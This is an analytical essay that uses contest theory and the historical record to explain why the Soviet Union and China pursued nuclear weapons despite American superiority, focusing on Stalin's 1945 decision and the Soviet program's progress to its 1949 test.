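# The Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs under American nuclear superiority, and what they show about races with a strong leader

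## The American lead and the idea that weaker rivals give up

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and China exploded its first on 16 October 1964. Both built the bomb as adversaries of the United States, which had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and had by far the largest economy in the world. Both continued although they could not hope to be first, and writers on arms races often cite them as proof that a rival's huge lead does not make a determined state quit.

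When competing is expensive, a weaker contestant that expects to lose has a reason to save its money, so it tries less or does not try at all. Economists call this the discouragement effect. If it applies to states, then when a leader (the state ahead in developing a weapon or technology) has a commanding advantage, the follower (the state trying to catch up) should drop back or never start. People conclude from the Soviet and Chinese cases that fear can cancel this effect. A follower that expects defeat to bring domination has more at stake than the prize itself, and may spend heavily despite poor odds.

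The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. President Harry Truman announced the first Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Three days earlier, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to declassified records that Burr (2009) assembled for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

The People's Republic of China never faced an American nuclear monopoly, because it was founded on 1 October 1949, a week after Truman announced the first Soviet test. But for its first fifteen years, its main adversary had the bomb and it did not. By the end of that period, several other states had the bomb too. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition, lists 1964 estimates of 5,221 warheads for the Soviet Union, 310 for Britain, 4 for France and 1 for China.

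### What a bomb program needs

The hardest part of a bomb program is producing fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can separate that isotope in large enrichment plants, or run reactors that turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium and then extract the plutonium chemically. Either way it needs ore, heavy industry, a lot of electricity and years of construction. More than four-fifths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, went to plants for producing fissile material. The state also needs physicists, explosives specialists and engineers to design the weapon, and it will normally want a full-scale test to check that the design works. Finally, it needs an aircraft or missile that can carry the weapon to a target.

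A country can test a bomb successfully well before it has a usable nuclear force. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could strike the northwestern United States and return, but could reach important targets farther east only on one-way flights. Even this estimate overstated Soviet capability, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, according to Burr, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

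### The size of the lead

Wealth matters in such a race mainly because it pays for the plants. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated 1950 output at about $1,460 billion for the United States, $510 billion for the Soviet Union and $240 billion for China, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. His estimates for 1960 were roughly $2,050 billion, $840 billion and $440 billion. The American economy was therefore nearly three times the size of the Soviet one in 1950 and a little under two and a half times in 1960. It was about six times the size of the Chinese economy in 1950 and between four and five times in 1960.

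Estimates for planned economies are rough, but a separate data set shows much the same pattern for China. According to *China versus the United States*, a study of China's confrontations with a nuclear-armed America, total American output was more than four times China's throughout 1950 to 1964 and at least five times in most years. Output per head is probably a better guide to what a government can spare for weapons, since the population has to be fed first. By that measure, American output was always at least ten times China's and usually at least fifteen times.

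China was also weak by other measures. In 1950 more than forty million Chinese were out of work and famine was widespread. The army relied heavily on captured equipment and Soviet supplies, and throughout the decade the United States spent more than eight times as much per member of its armed forces as China did. Lin Biao, one of China's senior commanders, estimated on the eve of the Korean War that an American division had ten to twenty times the firepower of a Chinese one. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1948 that China could at worst be "an inconsequential enemy".

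The lead in actual bombs followed a different course. The figures below for 1945 to 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), which also gives the explosive yields for every year. The warhead counts for 1962 and 1964 are from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

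| Year | American warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 9,189 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 16,944 |

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven, none fully assembled. Historians' counts differ somewhat. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for 1945 through 1949. On either count, most of the growth came in 1948 and 1949. Washington kept the totals secret at the time, so Soviet planners had to estimate the size of the arsenal they were responding to.

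China's position was much worse. Between 1950 and 1964 the American stockpile grew almost a hundredfold. Hydrogen bombs were added in 1954, and the stockpile's total yield rose from 73 megatons in 1953 to more than 9,000 in 1956. Longer-range bombers and in-flight refueling brought China's populated and industrial areas within reach. Long-range missiles began to enter service on land in 1959 and in submarines in 1960. Most of the weapons in the 1964 stockpile were tactical, meant for use on or near a battlefield, but 4,654 were strategic.

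The two followers faced different kinds of lead. Joseph Stalin's Soviet Union had an economy about a third the size of America's, but the American arsenal was still small. Mao Zedong's China had perhaps a sixth of American output in 1950 and faced an arsenal that grew by thousands of weapons a year in the late 1950s. If a large lead discourages weaker rivals from competing, China, more than the Soviet Union, should have given up, though it had a nuclear-armed ally for part of the period.

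### The discouragement effect

Economists formalize this idea with a game called the two-player all-pay auction. Each side chooses how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. The side that makes more effort wins the prize, but neither side recovers what it put in, which is why the game suits lobbying, election campaigns and research races. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses a contest with unequal stakes to explain why so few groups compete for political favors and why they spend so little relative to what the favors are worth. Its explanation is that contenders with less to gain tend to stay out.

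The key quantity is a contestant's stake, which is how much better off it is if it wins than if it loses. The stake also reflects the contestant's strength. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) divides the value of the prize by what a unit of effort costs the contestant, so a side that converts money into results less efficiently has a smaller stake, measured in units of effort. The leader's stake is v₁ and the follower's is v₂, with v₁ ≥ v₂.

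No stable outcome exists in which each side chooses a fixed level of effort. Suppose the leader were certain to put in as much effort as winning is worth to the follower. The follower would then make no effort, so the leader could cut its own to almost nothing, and the follower could then win with little effort. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable and picks its effort at random, with the stakes determining how likely each level is.

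The follower never spends more than v₂, because winning is not worth more than that to it. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by spending v₂, which leaves it a gain of v₁ − v₂. In equilibrium the leader has to do equally well at every level of effort it might choose, including levels barely above zero. A tiny effort can only earn v₁ − v₂ on average if the follower is often absent. If the follower stays out with probability p, the leader's tiny effort earns about p × v₁, and setting this equal to v₁ − v₂ gives

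p = 1 − v₂/v₁.

When the follower competes, its effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v₂, so it averages v₂/2. The follower competes with probability v₂/v₁, so its expected effort overall is v₂²/(2·v₁). The leader's expected effort is v₂/2.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to both sides, losing does no harm beyond the wasted effort, and each unit of effort is four times as burdensome for the follower as for the leader. (Four lies between the Soviet and Chinese output gaps with the United States in 1950, though a ratio of national outputs is a crude guide to what a bomb costs a command economy.) Then v₁ is 100 and v₂ is 25. The follower stays out 75 percent of the time. Its expected effort is 625/200, or about 3, and it wins one contest in eight. The leader also eases off, with an expected effort of 12.5 instead of the 50 it would make against an equal opponent.

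Experiments have given mixed results on how far real contestants behave this way. In those reported in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, people invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one, but they did not invest less against a weaker one, and the difference grew with the size of the prize. These results at least partly support the prediction about followers, though the participants were playing for modest sums in a laboratory.

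The theory also has a weakness, because the game above assumes that each side knows exactly what winning is worth to the other. That was hardly true of Washington and Moscow in 1946. In *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, Kirkegaard (2010) instead assumes that each side knows what winning is worth to itself but only the range of what it might be worth to its rival. Giving one side a slight advantage in an otherwise even match then makes both sides spend more. This result matters most for close races. As the gap becomes very large, the weaker side's expected spending still shrinks toward zero, and the American lead over China was very large.

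### What fear of losing adds

The discussion so far has assumed that a loser loses only what it spent on the race. A loser penalty is further harm to any contestant that fails to win, even one that never competed. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock 2012) includes this penalty in a contestant's "reach," defined as the value the contestant puts on its own victory minus the value it puts on a particular rival's victory. Reach is the most the contestant would spend to turn that rival's victory into its own. If the rival's victory would be a catastrophe, the second value is a large negative number, and subtracting it makes the reach larger.

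If the follower in the example faces a penalty of 300 for losing and winning is still worth 100, the two outcomes differ by 400. Dividing by its fourfold cost of effort gives a v₂ of 100, the same as the leader's stake. The follower now always competes, and its expected effort rises from about 3 to 50. It wins half the time, even though its cost of effort is still four times the leader's. The table also includes an intermediate case with a penalty of 100.

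| Follower's penalty for losing | v₂ | Chance it stays out | Its expected effort | Leader's expected effort | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75% | 3.1 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 25% |
| 300 | 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The larger the follower's handicap, the larger the penalty for losing must be to offset it. If effort costs the follower k times as much as the leader, and both sides value the prize equally, the penalty has to equal (k − 1) times the prize. With a cost ratio of three, about the Soviet output gap in 1950, losing would have to be twice as bad as winning is good. With a ratio of six, about the Chinese gap, it would have to be five times as bad. In these terms, anyone who argues that fear kept China in the race has to assume that the fear was very great.

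On average, the frightened follower ends up at −300, the same as if it had never competed, because its spending cancels out what it gains from sometimes winning. The leader's expected payoff also falls, from 75 in the first version of the example to zero when its rival is frightened. A leader in this model would therefore benefit from making defeat less frightening for the other side, if it could do so credibly.

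These results depend on the follower fearing defeat more than the leader does. Suppose the leader also faces a penalty of 300 for losing. Its stake rises to 400 while the follower's stays at 100, and the follower again stays out 75 percent of the time. The follower spends an average of 12.5 units, four times the roughly 3 it spent when neither side was afraid, but its chance of winning is again one in eight. Evidence that Soviet or Chinese leaders were frightened is therefore not enough to support the claim. The claim also requires that they had more to lose than the Americans did, by enough to make up for being poorer.

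The penalty also works only if it falls on quitters. If the follower could avoid the 300 by dropping out, competing would look much worse, because the follower would have to win three times in four just to break even, without counting its effort. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2010), in *Carrots and Sticks*, study contests whose organizer can punish poor performers. When nobody can leave, the threat of punishment can get more effort out of the contestants than a reward of the same size, if enough of them are capable. When they can leave, punishment drives the weaker ones out, much as an entry fee would.

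In the nuclear case, the penalty plausibly did fall on states that quit. A state that gave up on the bomb would still be vulnerable to someone else's, unless it came to terms with the leader or had an ally's protection. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti modeled this kind of harm in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996), where one buyer's acquisition of a weapon hurts those who do not acquire it. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser's payoff likewise falls as the winner's advantage grows. But harm that a state cannot avoid does not always push it to compete. In *Strategic nonparticipation* (1996), Jehiel and Moldovanu found that some players do best to stay out of a market even though staying out does not protect them.

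The model fits this history worst in assuming a single winner, with one side taking the whole prize and the other getting nothing, or worse. Under that assumption, the race to the bomb ended in July 1945, when the United States tested the first one, and the Soviet Union and China had nothing left to compete for. But a bomb is useful to a state even if a rival had one first. That alone could keep a follower going, even with no loser penalty. Moscow and Beijing's persistence is therefore weak evidence that fear of domination kept them going.

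## Why Stalin ordered a crash program in 1945

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research project on the atomic bomb into the Soviet state's first priority. His physicists had worked on the bomb since 1942, and his spies had reported on British and American work for even longer, so knowing about rival projects had not been enough to make him hurry. David Holloway, a historian at Stanford, reconstructed the decision in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and the Russian government has since released many of the orders.

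These papers show clearly what changed in August 1945, but they deal mostly with laboratories, plants and deadlines. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) describes a memorandum on methods of enriching uranium as the highlight of a further release in October 2025. Historians who study Stalin's reasons depend heavily on remarks that other people recalled years or decades later.

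### The wartime laboratory

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes a bomb possible. He correctly concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin twice to urge a Soviet project. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, such an appeal probably would not have made a difference by itself.

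Moscow already had better evidence from a Soviet agent, who in October 1941 had passed on a British government committee's report that a bomb could be built within a few years. German troops were then closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected disinformation. Reports of German atomic research later reached Stalin by another route. On 28 September 1942 he signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, according to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018.

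Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, had doubts about it because he could not see how it would help win the war. Recruiting was slow and uranium was scarce, and he pleaded with Beria for more support in a letter now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In December 1944, Stalin moved the project from Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, to Beria. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, takes this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead.

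If so, he was not yet willing to commit much to it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he estimated the whole project employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. As late as August, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get the uranium for a bomb.

Beria's suspicions may have played a part. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a letter in which a Soviet intelligence officer says Beria feared that the enemy was luring the country into huge spending on work that "had no future." This is one officer's recollection, but it fits the small budget.

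### Potsdam and Hiroshima

By July 1945 Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around the 10th of the month, with an expected force of 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). Stalin probably received this report just before he left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin. On 24 July Truman mentioned to him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

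The people present later disagreed about Stalin's brief reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, recalled only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod.

The accounts of his private reaction also come from memoirs. Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko each wrote that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. In the Nuclear Museum's version, Stalin says that the Americans want to "raise the price." In another, which Red Phoenix's *A remembrance* (2023) reproduces from Holloway's book, Molotov makes that remark and Stalin laughs. The historian Gregg Herken, quoted by Pruitt in an article for History.com, states as fact that Stalin immediately demanded faster work from Kurchatov. The memoirs agree well enough to make this plausible, but the order that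 changed the scale of the program came nearly four weeks later, after Hiroshima.

The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reprints the American minutes of Stalin's meeting with Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, on the evening of 8 August, two days after the attack. Stalin was calm. He said that Soviet scientists had also tried to make such a weapon but had not succeeded, and that it must have been very expensive. Harriman said it had cost more than two billion dollars. Stalin agreed that the bomb could mean the end of war and aggressors, but said the secret would have to be well kept. The minutes are better evidence of his words than any memoir, but he had good reason to hide any alarm from an American ambassador.

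### The Special Committee and the January meeting

The decree of 20 August created a Special Committee of nine people under Beria. Only two of them, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited. It controlled research, the search for uranium, the building of plants and the development of the bomb, and it answered directly to Stalin. It met more than 140 times before the Soviet leadership abolished it in June 1953, at the meeting where Beria was arrested. A second new body, the First Chief Directorate, managed the plants.

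Stalin met Kurchatov in Moscow for an hour on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. It is the best-documented conversation Stalin had about the bomb in these months, because Kurchatov's notes survive. In one translation (Kurchatov 1946, *Notes on the discussion*), Stalin dismisses small-scale work and wants the project run "on a Russian scale," with the broadest possible help from the state. He tells Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods. He also asks what German scientists have contributed and wants to use German people, equipment and factories as fully as possible.

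Stalin also talked about rewards. He said that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and that although the country had suffered greatly, it could still give several thousand people a very good life, with country houses and cars. The conversation then turned to whether some leading physicists, including Kapitsa, were really working for the good of the country.

Translators have rendered a much-quoted sentence of Stalin's in opposite ways. In one version, he wants the work done "quickly in the crude basic manner." In the other, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov*, he says that it is not necessary to work quickly and crudely. The first is probably correct, because it continues with a remark that all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, were crude to begin with. Both versions end with a request for a list of whatever would accelerate the work, so either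 one shows that Stalin wanted speed. Neither mentions the United States or the bomb's purpose.

The government's orders that spring matched what Stalin had promised. In April 1946 it set up a weapons laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11, and in June it ordered the laboratory to have a plutonium bomb ready to test by 1 January 1948. The laboratory could build without approved plans or cost estimates and pay whatever the work cost, as Goncharov and colleagues report. Its leaders had to report their progress every month. They missed the deadline by about twenty months, but the government had set it when the country was still rationing food and was short of almost everything.

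### What Hiroshima changed

The Soviet nuclear program's workforce grew from roughly 1,000 people in early 1945 to more than 600,000 in 1951, counting miners and construction workers. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country. Stalin would not have expanded an unproven industry on this scale at such a time unless he had changed his mind about its importance.

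Stalin appears to have ordered the crash program in late August 1945 because the United States had built the bomb and used it. He had known about the American project for years, so news of it cannot explain the decision. The end of the war probably helped by freeing labor and money, but it cannot be the main explanation, because Germany surrendered in May and the expansion that Beria and Kurchatov requested that month was still only laboratory work.

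Still, Stalin could have drawn several conclusions from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bomb worked, so money spent copying it would not be wasted. It was also more powerful than his agents had predicted. They had expected the plutonium design to yield 5 kilotons, and the Nagasaki bomb yielded about 21, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). And the only state that had the bomb was a rival that had shown it would use it. A ruler with no fear of the United States might have ordered a crash program for the first two reasons alone. The contrast between May and August is therefore strong evidence that American success changed Stalin's decision, but only weak evidence that he acted out of fear.

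### Fear of attack and fear of coercion

Stalin could have feared that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet cities. He could also have feared that American diplomats would use the bomb as leverage to dictate terms over Germany, Eastern Europe and Japan. An American study written soon after Hiroshima, which the rights group ICAAD has put online, makes much the same distinction. According to the study, the Soviet Union had already lost some of its freedom of action in peacetime and would be defenseless if war broke out. Either outcome would count as a loser penalty, but being outbargained is a much smaller one than being destroyed.

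Little from 1945 suggests that Stalin expected an early attack. In May and June 1945 he began demobilizing the army and returning factories to civilian production, and he continued through 1947. In July 1945 he told T. V. Soong, China's premier, that Germany and Japan would rise again. Holloway infers that Stalin expected the next great war in perhaps twenty or thirty years and thought it would start among the capitalist powers. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish Communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies decided wars, not atomic bombs, and that the Americans would not take up arms against the Soviet Union. According to Carnegie Quarterly, his spies had also given him reason to think the American stockpile was tiny. Holloway dates Stalin's worry that war might come sooner to the Korean War, which began after the first Soviet test.

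The case that Stalin feared coercion is stronger. American officials did hope to bargain with the bomb. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that it might be the "master card" in dealing with Moscow, as Burr documents. It would therefore have been reasonable for Stalin to suspect coercion, but this doesn't show that he did.

On 16 August Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy northern Hokkaido, in Japan, and Truman refused on the 18th. Stalin created the Special Committee on the 20th and called off the landing on the 22nd. Although the timing suggests that he had just realized how the American nuclear monopoly could limit his gains, Radchenko argues that he gave way because Hokkaido was not part of the bargain the Allies had struck at Yalta in February, and he did not want to endanger what he had gained there or his cooperation with Washington.

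A month later, when the foreign ministers met in London, Molotov stonewalled American demands over Romania and Bulgaria. He asked James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, whether he had "an atomic bomb in his side pocket," according to a history on the website of OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's information office. Stalin instructed Molotov to show "complete adamancy" because the Allies were trying to break his will. This is contemporary evidence, from Stalin himself, that he was determined to resist Allied pressure. But the lines Radchenko quotes concern that pressure in general and do not mention the bomb.

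In December 1945, Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador in Moscow, wrote to London that victory over Germany had convinced the Soviet leaders that national security was finally within reach. The atomic bomb, he wrote, had then upset a balance that seemed settled and made their huge army worth much less. Though written at the time, the report is a foreign diplomat's interpretation of leaders who did not confide in him.

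The most direct statements about Soviet motives are also the latest. *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (Zubok and Pleshakov, 1996) quotes Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb. He recalled that the government saw Hiroshima as "atomic blackmail" and as a threat of a new and even worse war. Khariton was close to the project but had no seat on the Special Committee, so he was describing the views of men above him, half a century later. His words also combine the fear of coercion with the fear of war, since blackmail works only if the victim thinks the threat might be carried out. *Hiroshima and the Cold War* quotes the writer Priscilla McMillan, who says only that Stalin "is said to have told" Kurchatov that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance.

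Holloway concludes that the immediate danger Stalin saw was "the threat of atomic diplomacy" and not a military threat. In the passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Holloway relies on what Stalin told Gromyko, as Gromyko remembered it. His conclusion still fits the evidence best. Stalin's demobilization is strong evidence that he did not fear an early attack, and his instructions to Molotov show that he was preoccupied with diplomatic pressure. But no contemporary document published so far shows Stalin giving that pressure as his reason for the August decree.

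### Was Stalin afraid at all?

Radchenko doubts that he was. In his reading, Stalin wanted the bomb as a status symbol for a great power and did not think much of it as a weapon. Radchenko cites the remark to Gomułka and the Soviet embassy staff in Tokyo, who visited Hiroshima and played down the damage.

The embassy's report is weak evidence for this. Molotov sent it to Stalin on 22 November 1945, three months after the decree, so it cannot have shaped the decision. Romei (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, notes that the embassy sent no scientists or technicians to the two cities. She argues that its staff wrote what they thought Stalin wanted to hear. If she is right, the report reflects his public line that the bomb frightened only people with weak nerves.

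That line is hard to interpret. Holloway thinks Stalin had two policies, to build a bomb as fast as possible and meanwhile to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit from theirs. The second required him to look unafraid whether he was or not. Radchenko accepts that even a frightened Stalin would probably not have made conciliatory gestures, so Stalin's toughness in negotiations cannot settle the dispute. Historians' portraits of him also vary, and the publisher's summary of a book by Craig and Radchenko describes a much more alarmed Stalin, who was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country.

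Status and fear of coercion are also hard to tell apart. A ruler who wants other powers to treat his country as an equal will resent any advantage that lets one of them dictate terms. Radchenko himself describes how Stalin, angry that Truman had shut him out of Japan, complained to Harriman that the Soviet Union was being treated there like "a piece of furniture." A Soviet bomb seemed likely both to raise the country's status and to make it harder to coerce.

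The whole debate assumes that Stalin's state of mind decided the matter. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, objects to this because Holloway says little about the politics among the men around Stalin. Beria had directed atomic espionage from the beginning of the war and always wanted to control more of the state, so a huge atomic program suited him. That might help explain how the program was run, but hardly why it expanded when it did, since he was already in charge of it in May 1945 and asked for so little.

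### Would another American policy have made a difference?

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb before it was used would open the way to international control. Holloway shared this view when he began his research but had abandoned it by the end. He now believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had told him everything about the American one at Potsdam and had never tried to bargain with it. Frankness might have left less bitterness, but Stalin would still have counted the American bomb in the balance of power.

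Other Soviet spending after the war also suggests that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did with theirs. He invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, none of which was an American monopoly. He had fought a ground war with little help from advanced science, had seen what his allies and enemies could do with it, and wanted those technologies before the next war. That motive does not explain the haste, however, because a war twenty or thirty years away would have allowed a slower and cheaper program.

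Holloway explains the haste by arguing that Stalin saw the American monopoly, more than the bomb itself, as the danger. If Holloway is right, the contest model with a single winner doesn't fit Stalin's position, because any working Soviet bomb would end the monopoly, even if it came years after the American one. Nor did Stalin have to outspend the United States. After Hiroshima he knew that a bomb could be built, and he had physicists who could build one, so he only had to decide whether ending the monopoly was worth the cost.

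## How the Soviet Union built a bomb by 1949

When Stalin ordered the crash program in August 1945, Kurchatov had good physicists and thousands of pages of stolen research, but very little uranium and no reactor. Making a plutonium bomb takes a series of steps, from mining uranium ore to shaping the plutonium, and a shortage at any step delays all the later ones.

### Uranium

The first experimental reactor alone might need 50 to 100 tons of uranium. The Soviet Union had begun small-scale mining at old radium mines near Leninabad, in Central Asia. But in late 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that surveyors had still not finished examining the deposits there (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, *Making the Russian Bomb*, 1995).

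Soviet ore was also poor. It often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50 percent uranium, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). At those grades, Soviet miners had to dig at least 25 times as much ore for each ton of uranium. The Soviet Union could not easily import better ore because the United States and Britain were buying it up.

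Victory over Germany eased the uranium shortage. In 1945 Avraami Zavenyagin, one of Beria's deputies, led a search party to Germany that brought back 100 metric tons of uranium, about twice what the first reactor would use. After that, the program relied increasingly on mines in countries the Red Army had occupied. East German mines produced about 15 tons of uranium in 1946 and 768 tons in 1949. Soviet mines, the most important of which were in Central Asia, increased their output from 50 tons to 279 over the same years. Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland supplied smaller amounts.

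### Graphite, metal and the first reactor

A reactor that burns natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Kurchatov chose graphite over heavy water, which his colleague Abram Alikhanov favored. Soviet planners calculated that graphite reactors could produce plutonium a year sooner, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), a patriotic account that draws on the archive of the laboratory Kurchatov founded.

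Graphite's drawback was that everything in the reactor had to be extremely pure, because traces of boron or cadmium soak up neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Yefim Slavsky, a metallurgist from the aluminum industry, took charge of making the graphite. At Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow, the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl and his team produced the uranium metal. Riehl's company had made uranium for Germany's unsuccessful wartime project. His team used metallic calcium to strip the other elements from a uranium compound, and the calcium had to contain less than one part per million of boron.

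Starting in August 1946, Kurchatov's group built four trial assemblies of uranium and graphite, measured each one and took it apart. The fifth became the working reactor, F-1. It contained about 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium, and it first sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, with Kurchatov at the controls.

Some accounts date this to 25 October 1946, but that is almost certainly wrong, because workers did not start building the final assembly until 15 November. The institute's history and Cochran and colleagues give the December date. So does *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (Lowenhaupt, 1973), the memoir of an American intelligence analyst who tracked the program and took the date from a 1967 Soviet history.

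Much of the reactor's uranium came from Germany, and Germans helped make the metal. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The World's Oldest Operating Reactor*, the design was apparently based on an American test reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, which Soviet spies had presumably reported on. Kovalchuk and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they present the reactor as proof of "the complete self-sufficiency of Soviet science and industry."

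### Plutonium from the Urals

F-1 ran at very low power and could make only minute amounts of plutonium. Kurchatov needed a much larger reactor for a bomb. He began designing it in 1945, more than a year before he could test the principle. In December 1945 the government chose a site beside a lake in the Chelyabinsk region of the Urals. The site was far from any border and had cooling water, power lines and a railway.

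The complex had three parts. The reactor reached full design power in June 1948. A chemical plant to separate plutonium from the irradiated uranium opened that December, and a plant to purify the plutonium and shape it into bomb parts opened in February 1949. By the middle of that year, the complex had produced enough plutonium for one bomb. When Stalin asked whether the same plutonium could make two weaker bombs, Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told him it could not.

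Khariton's design bureau worked at Sarov, a closed town about 400 kilometers east of Moscow. Its first bomb was almost an exact copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton said decades later that he had received full plans through espionage and that copying a proven design saved time and reduced the risk of a misfire. His bureau also developed its own designs, which were more than twice as powerful and much lighter, and tested two of them in September and October 1951. Soviet designers could therefore have built a bomb without the American plans, though perhaps not by 1949.

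In 1947 the government set aside a test site in the steppe of Kazakhstan, about 160 kilometers west of Semipalatinsk. Soldiers spent nearly two years building a steel tower for the bomb, surrounded by houses, bridges and a stretch of metro tunnel for the explosion to damage. They also set out tanks, aircraft and live animals. The bomb exploded at 7 a.m. local time on 29 August 1949, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Cochran and colleagues repeat a story that Beria gave the highest awards to the people he would have had shot if the test had failed.

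The Soviet Union took about as long as the United States to get from a working reactor to a bomb test. The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, a little over 31 months later. The Soviet program took 32 months. Measured from the decision to commit fully to building a bomb, the Soviet program was slower, taking four years compared with about three for the Americans. It had better information than the Americans had started with, but less industry and much less uranium.

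### The cost to a ruined country

The figure of more than 600,000 workers in 1951 overstates the labor behind the first test, because by then the program was building more reactors and preparing to manufacture bombs in quantity. Even at that size, the program employed only about one in 300 of the Soviet Union's roughly 180 million people, so the country could find the workers. Electricity, steel, pure chemicals and trained engineers were much scarcer, and every other ministry needed them to rebuild.

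Many of the workers were prisoners. Beria controlled the labor camps and could send as many inmates as the construction sites needed. The Urals plant was in a region that already had about a dozen camps.

The government hid its spending on the bomb program, so the cost is hard to estimate. Even a complete total in rubles would be misleading, because officials set the prices and convicts did much of the building. The timing gives some idea of the sacrifice, since the work continued through a famine. Drought ruined the 1946 harvest, the state went on collecting and exporting grain, and by common estimates the famine killed a million people or more in 1946 and 1947. Kurchatov's team assembled the first reactor in the autumn and winter of 1946. The famine had several causes, and the bomb program cannot have been the main one, but Stalin did not slow the program to relieve it.

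The program also harmed the plutonium plant's workers and neighbors. The historian Kate Brown writes that the plant's managers ran it on a "shoe-string budget" and saved money on training and safety. Security officials made workers memorize complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of what the radioactive materials could do to them. The plant's official history lists three accidents in four decades, but Brown found that accidents happened from the first day. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* reports that the plant also dumped radioactive waste into nearby waters from 1948 until the 1960s.

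Brown's description can be reconciled with Stalin's promise to provide whatever the project needed, and with the orders that let the design bureau pay any price, if managers spent freely on whatever brought the bomb closer and economized on everything else. An American program with the same deadline would probably have had to spend more to protect its workers, so part of the Soviet saving came from a willingness to harm people.

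### What made following cheaper

The Soviet Union also saved effort because the United States had gone first. American leaders had paid for enormous plants without knowing whether any bomb would work. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that a bomb was possible, which Steury, a historian on the CIA's staff, calls an "incalculable advantage." When a program's leaders know their goal is attainable, they can build production plants before the research is finished, and they have less reason to give up when something goes wrong.

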